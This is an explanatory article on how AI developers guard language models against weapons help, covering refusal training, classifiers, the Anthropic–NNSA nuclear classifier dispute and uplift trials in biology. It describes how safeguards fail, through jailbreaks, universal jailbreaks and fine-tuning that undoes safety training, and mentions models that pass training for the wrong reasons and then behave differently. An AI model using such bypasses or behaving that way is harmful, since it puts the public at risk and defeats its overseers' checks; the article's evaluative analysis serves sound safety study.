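# Real and symbolic safeguards against weapons help from language models

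## What does a developer promise when it says a model will not help build weapons?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that is trained on an enormous body of text and answers requests in ordinary language. The training text includes a great deal of science, so a model that can tutor a chemistry student may also be able to help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Developers respond with safeguards, which are measures to stop users getting harmful help from a model. Some work inside the model and others in the service around it, and companies describe them to the public in very different ways.

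OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, includes a red line that they "should never be used to facilitate" the creation of biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a usage policy that forbids customers to design, produce, acquire or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. When Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026, it claimed a 98% refusal rate on bioweapons, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026). Statements like these are now common, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the published safety policies of twelve companies. Some also have a legal purpose, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which exists partly to meet the requirements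 of a California law and a European Union code of practice.

OpenAI's red line states an aim. Anthropic's policy binds the customer but doesn't specify what the model will do, and Meta's percentage describes how a model answered a set of test questions. An outsider can't tell from any of these, as they stand, how much harder it has become to build a weapon. Working that out requires some knowledge of where a model's abilities come from and at what point the developer adds refusals.

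### How a model learns, and how it learns to refuse

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. In the first and longest phase of training, pre-training, the program tries to predict the text in billions or trillions of examples and adjusts its weights whenever it gets a prediction wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model contains no library of documents. Its knowledge of chemistry is spread across the same weights as its grammar and its cooking recipes, so nobody can open the file and delete the chemistry. Developers can remove dangerous material from the text before training, which is called data filtering, but sorting that much text is expensive and error-prone,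 and much of what might help an attacker also helps a doctor.

Pre-training gives a model broad abilities and no particular inclination to withhold them. The model learns to refuse in a second phase, when developers show it examples of good answers, including refusals, and reward it for answers preferred by human raters or by another AI system working from written principles. The part of this phase that teaches a model to turn down certain requests is called refusal training. By then, the model already has the knowledge. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, acknowledges that current safety training changes surface behaviour "without altering underlying model capabilities". A refusal is therefore rather weak evidence about what a model knows.

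Refusals can fail in two well-known ways. One is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a request it is supposed to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most requests in a subject. The other is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning is a common technique that a hospital might use to adapt a general model to radiology, but it changes the weights, which also determine what the model refuses. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a few dozen harmful examples have sometimes been enough to undo safety training.

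Refusals can also fail with no attacker involved. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its published rules are "not a claim" that its models already follow them perfectly. Training can lag behind the rules and can never cover every situation users bring. A model may also give the right answers during training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

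### What surrounds a hosted model

Most people use hosted models, which run on the developer's servers, so the developer can add further checks to each request. The company can ask who a customer is before opening an account. A classifier, a separate program that labels conversations as harmful or harmless, can inspect each message before the main model replies and inspect the reply as the model writes it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are themselves versions of Claude. When one of them flags a conversation, the service can give the main model extra instructions or stop the answer. Staff can then warn the customer or close the account. Anthropic also summarizes interactions to catch activity that looks harmful only when many of them are viewed together.

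Anthropic's recent models show how separate these outer layers are from the model. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model, to a small group of approved organisations. When Fable's classifiers detected a request about biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic planned to let selected biology researchers use the newer model with that block removed. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) continues the arrangement, with a verification programme for life-science organisations that want the less restricted version. Fable's limits on biology therefore come from a restriction that Anthropic controls, not from a lack of knowledge, and Anthropic has already loosened that restriction once. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*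 (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false refusals (the blocking of legitimate requests), while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

A developer cannot switch off an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, because anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and alter them. This has considerable benefits, since researchers can study the model closely, small organisations can adapt it cheaply and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But the developer cannot see requests, cut off a user, recall the weights or make anyone install a fix. It can supply a classifier with the download, but users can choose not to run it. Two cases fall between hosted and open-weight models. Some hosted services let customers fine-tune a model through the company's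 own interface, where the company can still screen the training examples. And if a hosted model's weights are stolen, the thief can use it like an open-weight model, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

### Four promises in one sentence

"Our model will not help anyone build a weapon" can mean at least four things.

The most ambitious reading of the promise is that the model lacks the knowledge to help. This is a claim about the weights, and if it is true, the promise holds without filters or refusals. The claim is false if the model gives useful answers once someone has disabled its refusals, so a refusal is not evidence for it. It is also false if the model can work out the missing knowledge from harmless things it did learn, a possibility that the Frontier Model Forum raises about filtered training data. The claim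 fails in a weaker sense if the model lacks the knowledge on release but a user can restore it by fine-tuning the model or supplying documents in the conversation. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, though "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

A company may instead be saying that its model declines to share what it knows. That is a claim about behaviour, so the model may still have the knowledge. A jailbreak makes the claim false, as does fine-tuning that removes the refusals. Sometimes neither is needed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that some systems answered certain malicious requests outright.

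Meta's 98% belongs under this second reading, but it is hard to interpret. Suppose that each attempt at a forbidden question had an independent 2% chance of getting through. Someone who tried fifty times would then succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Real refusals are not independent, however, and the percentage alone does not show which questions get through. They might be borderline questions with harmless answers, in which case the figure understates the safeguard, or a few serious questions that the model answers every time, in which case a single attempt at one of them would succeed.

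A developer may also promise that its service will block a harmful answer, whatever the model itself would have said. A classifier can block the harmful answer a jailbroken model gives, so a successful jailbreak does not by itself break this promise. The promise is broken if the classifier misses a harmful answer, or if users can reach the same model by a route where the classifier does not run. It also applies only to a particular date, since the company can loosen the block within hours. The developer of an open-weight model can make this promise only about the copy it hosts itself.

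Last, the company may promise to find and remove the user. Some harmful answers will still get out, so the company has to catch the person before those answers add up to anything. This approach is reasonable if a weapons project needs many questions over many weeks, but poor if one good answer is enough. It also requires the company to keep records. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, Anthropic requires all traffic, including business customers', to be retained for 30 days. It says it aims to make any remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. The promise fails if nobody reads the alerts, if the warning comes after the user has what they wanted, or if the same person returns the next day under another name.

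When people conflate these four claims, they tend to count evidence for one as evidence for another. A high refusal rate supports the claim that the model will decline, but not the claim that it lacks the knowledge. A clause in a usage policy supports none of the four on its own, though it gives the company grounds to close an account if someone notices a violation. OpenAI similarly notes that its own rules describe the model and not the whole product.

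### Meaningful and symbolic safeguards

A company may keep its promise to the letter and still change nothing, so the working definitions used here are based on results. A safeguard is meaningful if it measurably lowers what a stated kind of actor can achieve, compared with the same model unguarded. It is symbolic if it produces refusals or announcements without that measurable effect, even if the company spent a great deal of money on it in good faith. If nobody has run the comparison, the right label is "unknown".

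Applying the definitions takes three comparisons, the first of which is between actors with different levels of skill. A refusal that stops a beginner may delay a trained specialist by only an hour. OpenAI's risk tiers for CBRN weapons reflect this difference. The second tier covers a model that gives novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The third includes a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The same safeguard could be meaningful at one tier and symbolic at the other.

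Testers also need an unguarded version of the model, with its refusals and filters off. Without it, a tester who gets no useful answer can't tell whether the safeguards are strong or the model lacks the knowledge. When the UK AI Security Institute judges a jailbreak, it compares the accuracy of the answers with that of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The remaining comparison is with what the actor could do without any model, using search engines, books and colleagues. A model's uplift is how much it raises someone's chance of success above that baseline. Researchers can't test this with real attacks, so they use substitutes. The Frontier Model Forum describes one design in which novices attempt a simulation of the central steps of an attack, some with a model and some without, and researchers compare the success rates. In a UK AI Security Institute study of written plans, non-experts'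 odds of producing a feasible plan for a difficult biology experiment were 4.7 times as high with advanced models as with the internet alone. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), this would mean about 54% succeeded in the other group, a rate 2.7 times as high rather than 4.7. Writing a feasible plan is also much easier than making the experiment work, and building a weapon is harder still.

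How much a model appears to help can depend on the baseline. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The same model could appear to help much less if it were measured against everything available today, including rival models.

For one kind of actor and one goal, let N be the chance of success with no model, U the chance with the unguarded model, and G the chance with the guarded one. The unguarded model's uplift is U − N, and the safeguard removes U − G of it. Suppose N is 2%, U is 10% and G is 3%. The safeguard then removes seven of the eight percentage points that the model would have added, which is a meaningful reduction. If all three figures are 2%, the safeguard is symbolic because the model provides no uplift to remove. The safeguard is also symbolic if N is 2% and both U and G are 10%, because the model adds eight points and the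 safeguard removes none of them.

An everyday version is a corridor with two locked doors, where an excellent lock protects an empty room and a lock that opens with a hard push protects a room full of valuables. A visitor who tries both handles finds both doors shut and cannot tell them apart. The owner should treat them differently, because a better lock on the empty room would waste money, while the full room needs either a better lock or fewer valuables in it. A room also counts as empty here if everything in it is available at the public library across the street.

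Critics say that refusal safeguards can be bypassed or that they guard information the model never had, and they sometimes make both complaints about the same company. For the first, they cite results such as the UK AI Security Institute's, whose testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they had examined. They raise the second most often about nuclear weapons, because they doubt that a model ever learned the secrets a filter is meant to protect. OpenAI partly supports this doubt. It notes that the expertise needed to make a working nuclear weapon is classified and that the materials are hard to get, and it builds its own safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats.

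## Does a refusal mean anything if the model never learned the dangerous knowledge?

The doubt about nuclear secrets became a public dispute in 2025. On 21 August, Anthropic announced a classifier, built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), that identifies conversations about developing nuclear weapons. The NNSA is the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile. Two months later Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in nuclear safety, dismissed the project as security theatre. She argued that Claude had probably never learned any nuclear secrets, so the classifier had nothing to protect.

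### How Anthropic and the NNSA built the classifier

A private company can't easily check on its own whether its model gives away nuclear secrets, because most of its staff aren't allowed to know them. If Claude produced a secret design detail, an ordinary engineer couldn't tell it from a plausible invention, but NNSA scientists could. From April 2024 they served as a red team, a group that tries to defeat a safeguard so that its owner can measure and repair it. They began with Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret computing environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

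After a year of this, the partners started building a classifier, which Anthropic compares to a spam filter. They based it on the NNSA's list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation concerns weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list is controlled, but the agency wrote it so that Anthropic's staff could read it.

Testing the classifier required conversations whose correct labels were known. Anthropic didn't want to expose its users' conversations, and the NNSA had classified information to protect. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the NNSA and generated more like them, over 300 in all according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels, Anthropic refined the tool, and the two repeated the process.

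In the published test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries, labelled the other 5.2% benign, and flagged none of the harmless queries. It labelled 96.2% of all queries correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first reported the 5.2% as harmless conversations labelled harmful, then corrected it. Missing a harmful query lets a dangerous conversation through, while flagging a harmless one can put a student's coursework under suspicion.

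We can also estimate the share of harmful prompts in the test, h, from the three percentages. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so 0.052 × h = 0.038, which makes h about 0.73. In a set of 300, that would be about 220 harmful prompts and 80 harmless ones. In ordinary use, almost all prompts are harmless, and Anthropic describes nuclear conversations as rare, so the 96.2% can't be carried over to that setting.

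Anthropic next ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's live traffic, where it raised false alarms. People were discussing nuclear weapons because of events in the Middle East, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussion of the news.

The evidence that the classifier catches real misuse is weaker. In Anthropic's example, its own red teamers set off the classifier with deliberately concerning prompts, without knowing it was running. This was a fair blind test, but openly alarming prompts are probably the easiest to catch. Anthropic's announcement included no detection rate for users who disguise what they want.

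### Khlaaf's objection

Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is often critical of the AI industry. She doesn't reject AI safety work in general. As recently as November 2026 she was distinguishing real safety concerns from what she considers unsubstantiated claims about extinction, according to the AI Now Institute. She made her case against the classifier in WIRED, in an article by Gault (2025), *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*. Set out in steps, it goes roughly like this:

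1. A language model is only as good as its training data.
2. The nuclear knowledge that matters most is secret, and Anthropic probably never trained Claude on it.
3. Claude therefore probably couldn't give much help with a nuclear weapon, whatever anyone asked.
4. If a red team questions such a model and finds nothing, it has found missing capability. It hasn't shown that its questions were thorough or that any safeguard worked.
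5. A classifier built on that inconclusive result and on common nuclear knowledge is therefore not an adequate safeguard.

The AI Now Institute's summary is blunter. It calls Anthropic's promise "both a magic trick and security theater" and the classifier moot.

Khlaaf also objects to the word "safeguard", which has a settled meaning in nuclear law. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), which she co-wrote, defines nuclear safeguards as technical and legal measures that keep states from diverting material from civil programmes to weapons. States accept these measures mainly through the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A filter on chatbot conversations does not do this, so her objection to the name is fair, but the objection has no bearing on whether the filter works.

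Anthropic told WIRED that much of its safety work, including the classifier, is meant to prepare for future risks. Oliver Stephenson, an AI specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, thought the concern was worth taking seriously, though he didn't find current models very worrying in most cases. He considered some caution prudent because nobody knew what models would be able to do in five years. But he wanted Anthropic to say more about the danger it had in mind, and he warned that secrecy leaves the public having to trust whoever decides what such a classifier looks for.

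### What a red team learns when it finds nothing

Step 4 is the strongest part of the argument. Anthropic's announcement didn't disclose what the NNSA's testers found, so Khlaaf's point is conditional. Suppose the testers questioned Claude for a year and got nothing useful. Without an unguarded version for comparison, that result could mean that Claude lacked the knowledge, that it refused to share it, or that the testers asked the wrong questions.

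Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version, produced during training, that has no safeguards. If experts with security clearance questioned that version at length and got no dangerous information, the most likely explanation would be that the model lacked the knowledge. Anthropic's announcement of the classifier did not specify whether the version the NNSA tested had safeguards.

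Step 5 is also sound if it means only that the classifier's value is unproven. But "moot" and "theater" mean that the classifier is useless, which is a much stronger claim. A test that can't distinguish a working safeguard from a missing capability can't show that the safeguard fails, either. On the definitions used here, the classifier counts as "unknown". Khlaaf can call it "useless" only if the first two steps are true and stay true as models improve.

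The evidence for step 2 is circumstantial. Anthropic says it trained Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Its web crawler doesn't enter password-protected pages. This fits Khlaaf's assumption but doesn't confirm it, because Anthropic describes the data in very general terms and doesn't say what the private datasets contain. The description also concerns models released in September 2026, more than two years after the NNSA began its tests.

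Khlaaf's own research suggests that step 2 may not stay true. *Fission for Algorithms* describes AI companies moving closer to sensitive nuclear data. Microsoft, for example, has said that using generative AI for nuclear licensing requires "real-time and project specific data", and OpenAI has a partnership with US national laboratories on nuclear weapons security. The knowledge needed for power plants overlaps with that needed for weapons. The AI Now Institute warns that a model trained on sensitive nuclear data would acquire some weapons capability, and that attackers can get round any guardrail added afterwards.

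Critics often complain both that a company's filter has no purpose before the model learns the secrets and that it can't be relied on afterwards. The two complaints are compatible, and if both are right, the sensible thing to control is the data, as data filtering does for biology. But the second complaint overlooks that getting round a filter may still take a determined person weeks of work, or bring them to the company's attention.

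Khlaaf's doubt about "common nuclear knowledge" is also weaker than it looks. A classifier only has to recognise what someone is asking for, and people who know the secrets can write a list of warning signs that doesn't contain them. A security guard can likewise stop a stranger on the way to the vault without knowing the combination. A fairer criticism is that the test prompts and the risk indicators both came from the NNSA, so a high score shows that the classifier recognises the risks the agency had in mind, but not whether the agency missed any.

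Some nuclear dangers don't depend on secret designs. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* gives a different example of misuse, the targeting of facilities that process nuclear or radiological materials. A model could conceivably help with this without containing any information about the inside of a warhead. It is unclear whether the NNSA classifier would detect such misuse, since Anthropic describes it as a tool for detecting weapons development.

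The objection does not apply well to biology and chemistry. In the September 2026 system card, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon, although only trials with real people can show how much it would help in practice. The card's table of contents has no heading for nuclear weapons. The NNSA may still be testing, but outsiders have no comparable judgement for the field in which Khlaaf made her argument.

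### Can a model work out what nobody taught it?

"Only as good as its training data" can mean that a model can't state a fact that wasn't in its training data and that it can't derive, which is almost trivially true. It can also mean that a model can't reach a conclusion nobody has written down. Khlaaf seems to rely on something like the second meaning, because she told WIRED that the science didn't support the idea that nuclear capabilities would emerge without further training. Evidence from the following year makes the second meaning very hard to defend as a general rule.

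Some of the clearest evidence comes from physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists and tested five AI agents on them. These agents are language models that can use tools, for example to write and run code. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. In one, the agent had to redo a published calculation about five-dimensional black holes in four dimensions, which meant adapting the equations and solving them numerically by computer. An author of the original paper spent about a day on this problem.

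OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

They also ran the test without web access. Astra still solved 46 problems, as did Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, even though many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading models have memorised large parts of the theoretical physics literature. That matters for nuclear knowledge too, because anyone who wanted to assemble what is openly known once had to find and read it. Stephenson had raised a similar possibility in WIRED, that a model might combine information from many publications.

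Training data clearly isn't the only thing that limits what a model can do, either. Every developer has access to the physics literature, yet scores on the version with web access ranged from 21 out of 50 for the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to 49 for Astra. In mathematics, AI agents have settled famous open questions with proofs that were in no training set, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

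These results don't necessarily apply to nuclear weapons. The proofs follow from axioms found in textbooks, and the physics problems could be solved by working carefully from public equations and constants. Chandra and colleagues call the physics problems "turn-the-crank" problems, in which known techniques extend an existing result, and they note that agents haven't yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Physicists reach a concrete calculation only late in their work, after they have chosen a theory and found the right question to ask about it. In the researchers' experience, current agents are poor at changing direction when a problem turns out to be too hard.

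Some weapons knowledge can't be deduced from public information because it rests on experiments whose results governments keep secret. A model that has never seen those results can't work them out if the underlying theory is too incomplete to predict them. Weapon designs are also harder to check. The physicists could settle a disagreement with Astra by redoing the calculation, and a computer can verify a formal proof line by line. Someone with a weapon design from a chatbot has no such check, and a wrong answer stated confidently may look exactly like a right one.

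The only problem that every agent failed was a little like this. The agents had to infer the equation that produced a given curve, while the person who set the problem already knew it. One question out of 50 is weak evidence for any theory, and its wording was also slightly tricky.

However, the line between calculation and experiment isn't fixed. Another problem in the set concerned air or water flowing over a flat plate, which an engineer might once have tested in a wind tunnel. The agents could simulate it because the equations of fluid flow are public. Only people with clearance can judge how much of the secret part of weapons science could be calculated in the same way, and a public benchmark can't settle that question.

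Khlaaf's first two steps were therefore a good reason to doubt that the Claude models of 2024 and 2025 could help much with a nuclear weapon, but they are a weaker reason to doubt it of the models of late 2026. This makes Anthropic's answer about future risks more reasonable than it may have sounded at the time, though it doesn't show that the newer models are dangerous. OpenAI's point that the materials are hard to get still applies, however good a model is at physics.

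### Would the classifier work if there were something to guard?

If the classifier is a precaution against later models, it has to handle real traffic when those models arrive. The absence of false alarms, the most reassuring figure in Anthropic's announcement, is little evidence that it will.

In a hypothetical test, a classifier flags none of 150 harmless prompts. Its actual false-alarm rate could still be well above zero, because a small sample can easily miss a rare error. If the rate were 2%, the chance of 150 correct results in a row would be 0.98^150, or about 4.8%. By convention, statisticians reject an explanation when that chance falls below 5%, so the test only just rules out a rate of 2% and does not rule out slightly lower rates, such as 1.9%.

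Suppose the company runs the classifier on a million conversations, of which one in 10,000 is concerning, and the classifier catches 95% of those. The table compares a false-alarm rate of 2% with one of 0.01%.

| Per million conversations (invented figures) | False-alarm rate 2% | False-alarm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Concerning conversations | 100 | 100 |
| Concerning conversations caught | 95 | 95 |
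| Harmless conversations flagged | about 20,000 | about 100 |
| Share of flags that are real | about 1 in 210 | about 1 in 2 |

At the higher rate, nearly every flag is false, while at the lower rate, close to half of flagged conversations contain something that matters. A test with no false alarms on 150 harmless prompts is consistent with any rate from 0.01% to just under 2%, so it can't show which column is closer to the truth. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% with the same confidence would take about 30,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

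Anthropic's real test probably had fewer harmless prompts than the invented one. If it had about 80, as the published percentages suggest, finding no false alarms is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3.7%. This limit assumes that the prompts were a fair sample of what harmless users write. The false flags during the news from the Middle East suggest that they weren't, and Anthropic acknowledges that real conversations often fall into grey areas that synthetic ones don't capture well.

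A classifier that raises many false flags can still be useful. If a flag only sends the conversation to a second tool for review, the main downside is the extra computing time, and a good second tool could discard most of the 20,000 false flags before a person looked at them. If flags block answers or put accounts at risk, they harm thousands of students, engineers and journalists for every hundred concerning conversations. Anthropic's two-stage arrangement is the sensible one for rare events. Anthropic reported that the second stage worked on the news conversations, but it didn't publish how many flags the first stage raised or how many survived review.

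At the time of the announcement, Anthropic was checking only some of Claude's traffic, so the 94.8% applies at best to the conversations it checked. If it checked one in ten (another invented figure), the classifier would catch fewer than 10% of all concerning conversations.

This kind of precaution also needs updating, because a list of indicators drawn from tests on older models may miss what a newer one can do. Anthropic can keep running the classifier without the NNSA's help, but it would struggle to check on its own whether the list still covers the right things. Politics has complicated its relationship with the agency. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over AI safeguards (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). An NNSA spokesperson then said that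 the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company and its uses of the technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

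## How much would an unguarded model help someone build a weapon?

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stricter protections against weapons misuse. Anthropic described this as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science background who tried to develop weapons, though it had not established that the model would. A refusal matters only if the model could otherwise help, and several groups have since tried to measure how much help models can give.

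Evidence on how much an unguarded model would help someone build a weapon comes from knowledge tests, probing by experts and controlled trials with people. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) uses these three categories to survey how developers assess misuse. The results can look contradictory, mostly because each method leaves out a different part of the problem.

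### Knowledge tests and expert probing

A knowledge test, or benchmark, is a fixed set of questions that a computer can give to each new model and mark automatically, so it is easy to repeat. Some of these tests are very hard. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about things that go wrong in virology laboratories, written by specialists with PhDs. Expert virologists with internet access average only 22.1% on it, according to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026).

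The UK AI Security Institute first saw a model beat human experts on its laboratory troubleshooting questions in mid-2024. By late 2025, the best models scored a little over 80%, almost 90% higher than the experts' 44%.

Outscoring experts on a virology test doesn't show that a model is a better virologist. Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% on the test, above the average expert, and Amazon still placed it below the company's threshold for weapons risk. The test doesn't measure the abilities of the person using the model, who has to know what to ask, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one. Some tests have also become too easy to measure progress. Nova 2.0 Lite scored nearly twice as high as the older Nova 1.0 Pro on the virology test, but both scored about 82% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology.

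Expert probing goes deeper because specialists question a model for hours or days, follow up on vague answers and notice mistakes an automatic marker would miss. This is a good way to discover what a model can do for a skilled user. But the outcome depends heavily on which experts take part and what resources they have, and there is usually no comparison group. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that probing can prove that a dangerous ability exists without showing whether ordinary users would benefit from it.

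A controlled trial can directly measure how much an unguarded model helps by comparing people who have the model with people who have only the internet. These trials are slow and expensive, and the participants are volunteers doing harmless tasks, so they are imperfect stand-ins for someone building a weapon.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial at a laboratory bench, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone.

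Each person worked alone over 39 four-hour sessions on five harmless tasks that resemble steps in advanced virus research. The researchers stated the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick their supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so this was close to a test of unguarded models, although that doesn't undo refusal training.

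Three of the tasks formed a core sequence, and the researchers had committed in advance to judge the trial by how many people finished all three. Four people with models did so (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference of one person.

The trial was too small to show that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. Because hardly anyone did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The data are reasonably compatible with a success rate anywhere from about a quarter as high with models to 2.6 times as high (the 95% confidence interval).

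The models look more useful if we count partial progress. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a task that involved keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant.

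Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, but it uses much more of the data. The result suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, at least for these models and users.

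The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The researchers consulted funders about the design but gave them no authority over it. They also registered their main measure before the work began, which makes it harder to reinterpret the results to suit a preferred conclusion.

Other hands-on evidence is thinner. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Employees who had never done laboratory biology attempted a routine exercise with bacteria, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. The researchers recorded which parts people completed and watched how they used the AI and the equipment and interacted with one another. They assumed that a lack of skill, more than a lack of knowledge, often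 stops an untrained person. A pilot like this is better for finding where people get stuck than for measuring the size of an effect, and Hong and colleagues list it among earlier studies that were very small, short or both.

The UK AI Security Institute reports more positive results from its internal studies, in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Its trends report gives no figures for these studies. Heavier use may not explain the success, since a determined person may both ask the model more questions and try harder at the bench. In the Massachusetts trial, people who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check.

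### Larger gains on paper

Trials that stop at written or computer work have found much bigger effects. In the UK AI Security Institute's study of experimental plans, models raised non-experts' odds of success 4.7-fold (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* described this as "almost five times more likely", but that would be nearly right only if very few people succeeded without a model.

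*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of work. The team was mainly from Scale AI, a company that supplies and tests AI training data, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered difficult biology questions over two months, sometimes with models and sometimes without. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and programming experience, typically did one longer computing task each. The most involved tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

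Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16, though they still got most answers wrong. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts working without AI scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which makes the comparison with them less impressive.

| Trial | Work | Without models | With models | Effect of models (95% range) |
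|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Three laboratory tasks, all completed | 6.6% | 5.2% | Success rate × 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues | Typical laboratory task, estimated from pooled data | – | – | Success rate × 1.4 (0.74–2.62) |
| UK AI Security Institute | Writing a feasible experimental plan | – | – | Odds × 4.7 (2.8–7.9) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology questions and computing tasks | about 5% | over 17% | Odds × 4.16 (2.63–6.87) |

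The results conflict less than the headlines suggest. If the starting success rate is 5%, the low end of Zhang and colleagues' range would raise it to about 2.4 times that level, which is within the laboratory range. The central estimates are still far apart, at roughly 1.4 times for the laboratory work and 3.5 times for the written and computing tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also infer that current safeguards hardly hinder misuse, because nearly 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Participants who didn't mention an obstacle may never have met one, and developers may not have meant to block test questions about laboratory troubleshooting.

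### Why the bench is harder than the page

Written tests can show a much larger effect than laboratory trials, partly because a correct plan still has to be carried out. Suppose half of novices can plan a project correctly and one in ten of those can carry out the plan, so that 5% finish. A model that raises the planning figure to 90% but doesn't improve practical skill raises the share who finish only to 9%. On a written test, this model would look transformative, because the odds of a correct plan would rise ninefold. In a laboratory trial with 75 people in each group, about seven would finish with the model and four without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

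Novices also get less out of a model than it can provide. Specialists write the benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A beginner may not know which details matter or notice a wrong answer. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, by 49% to 25% on one set of questions. The participants' own judgement was evidently making some answers worse.

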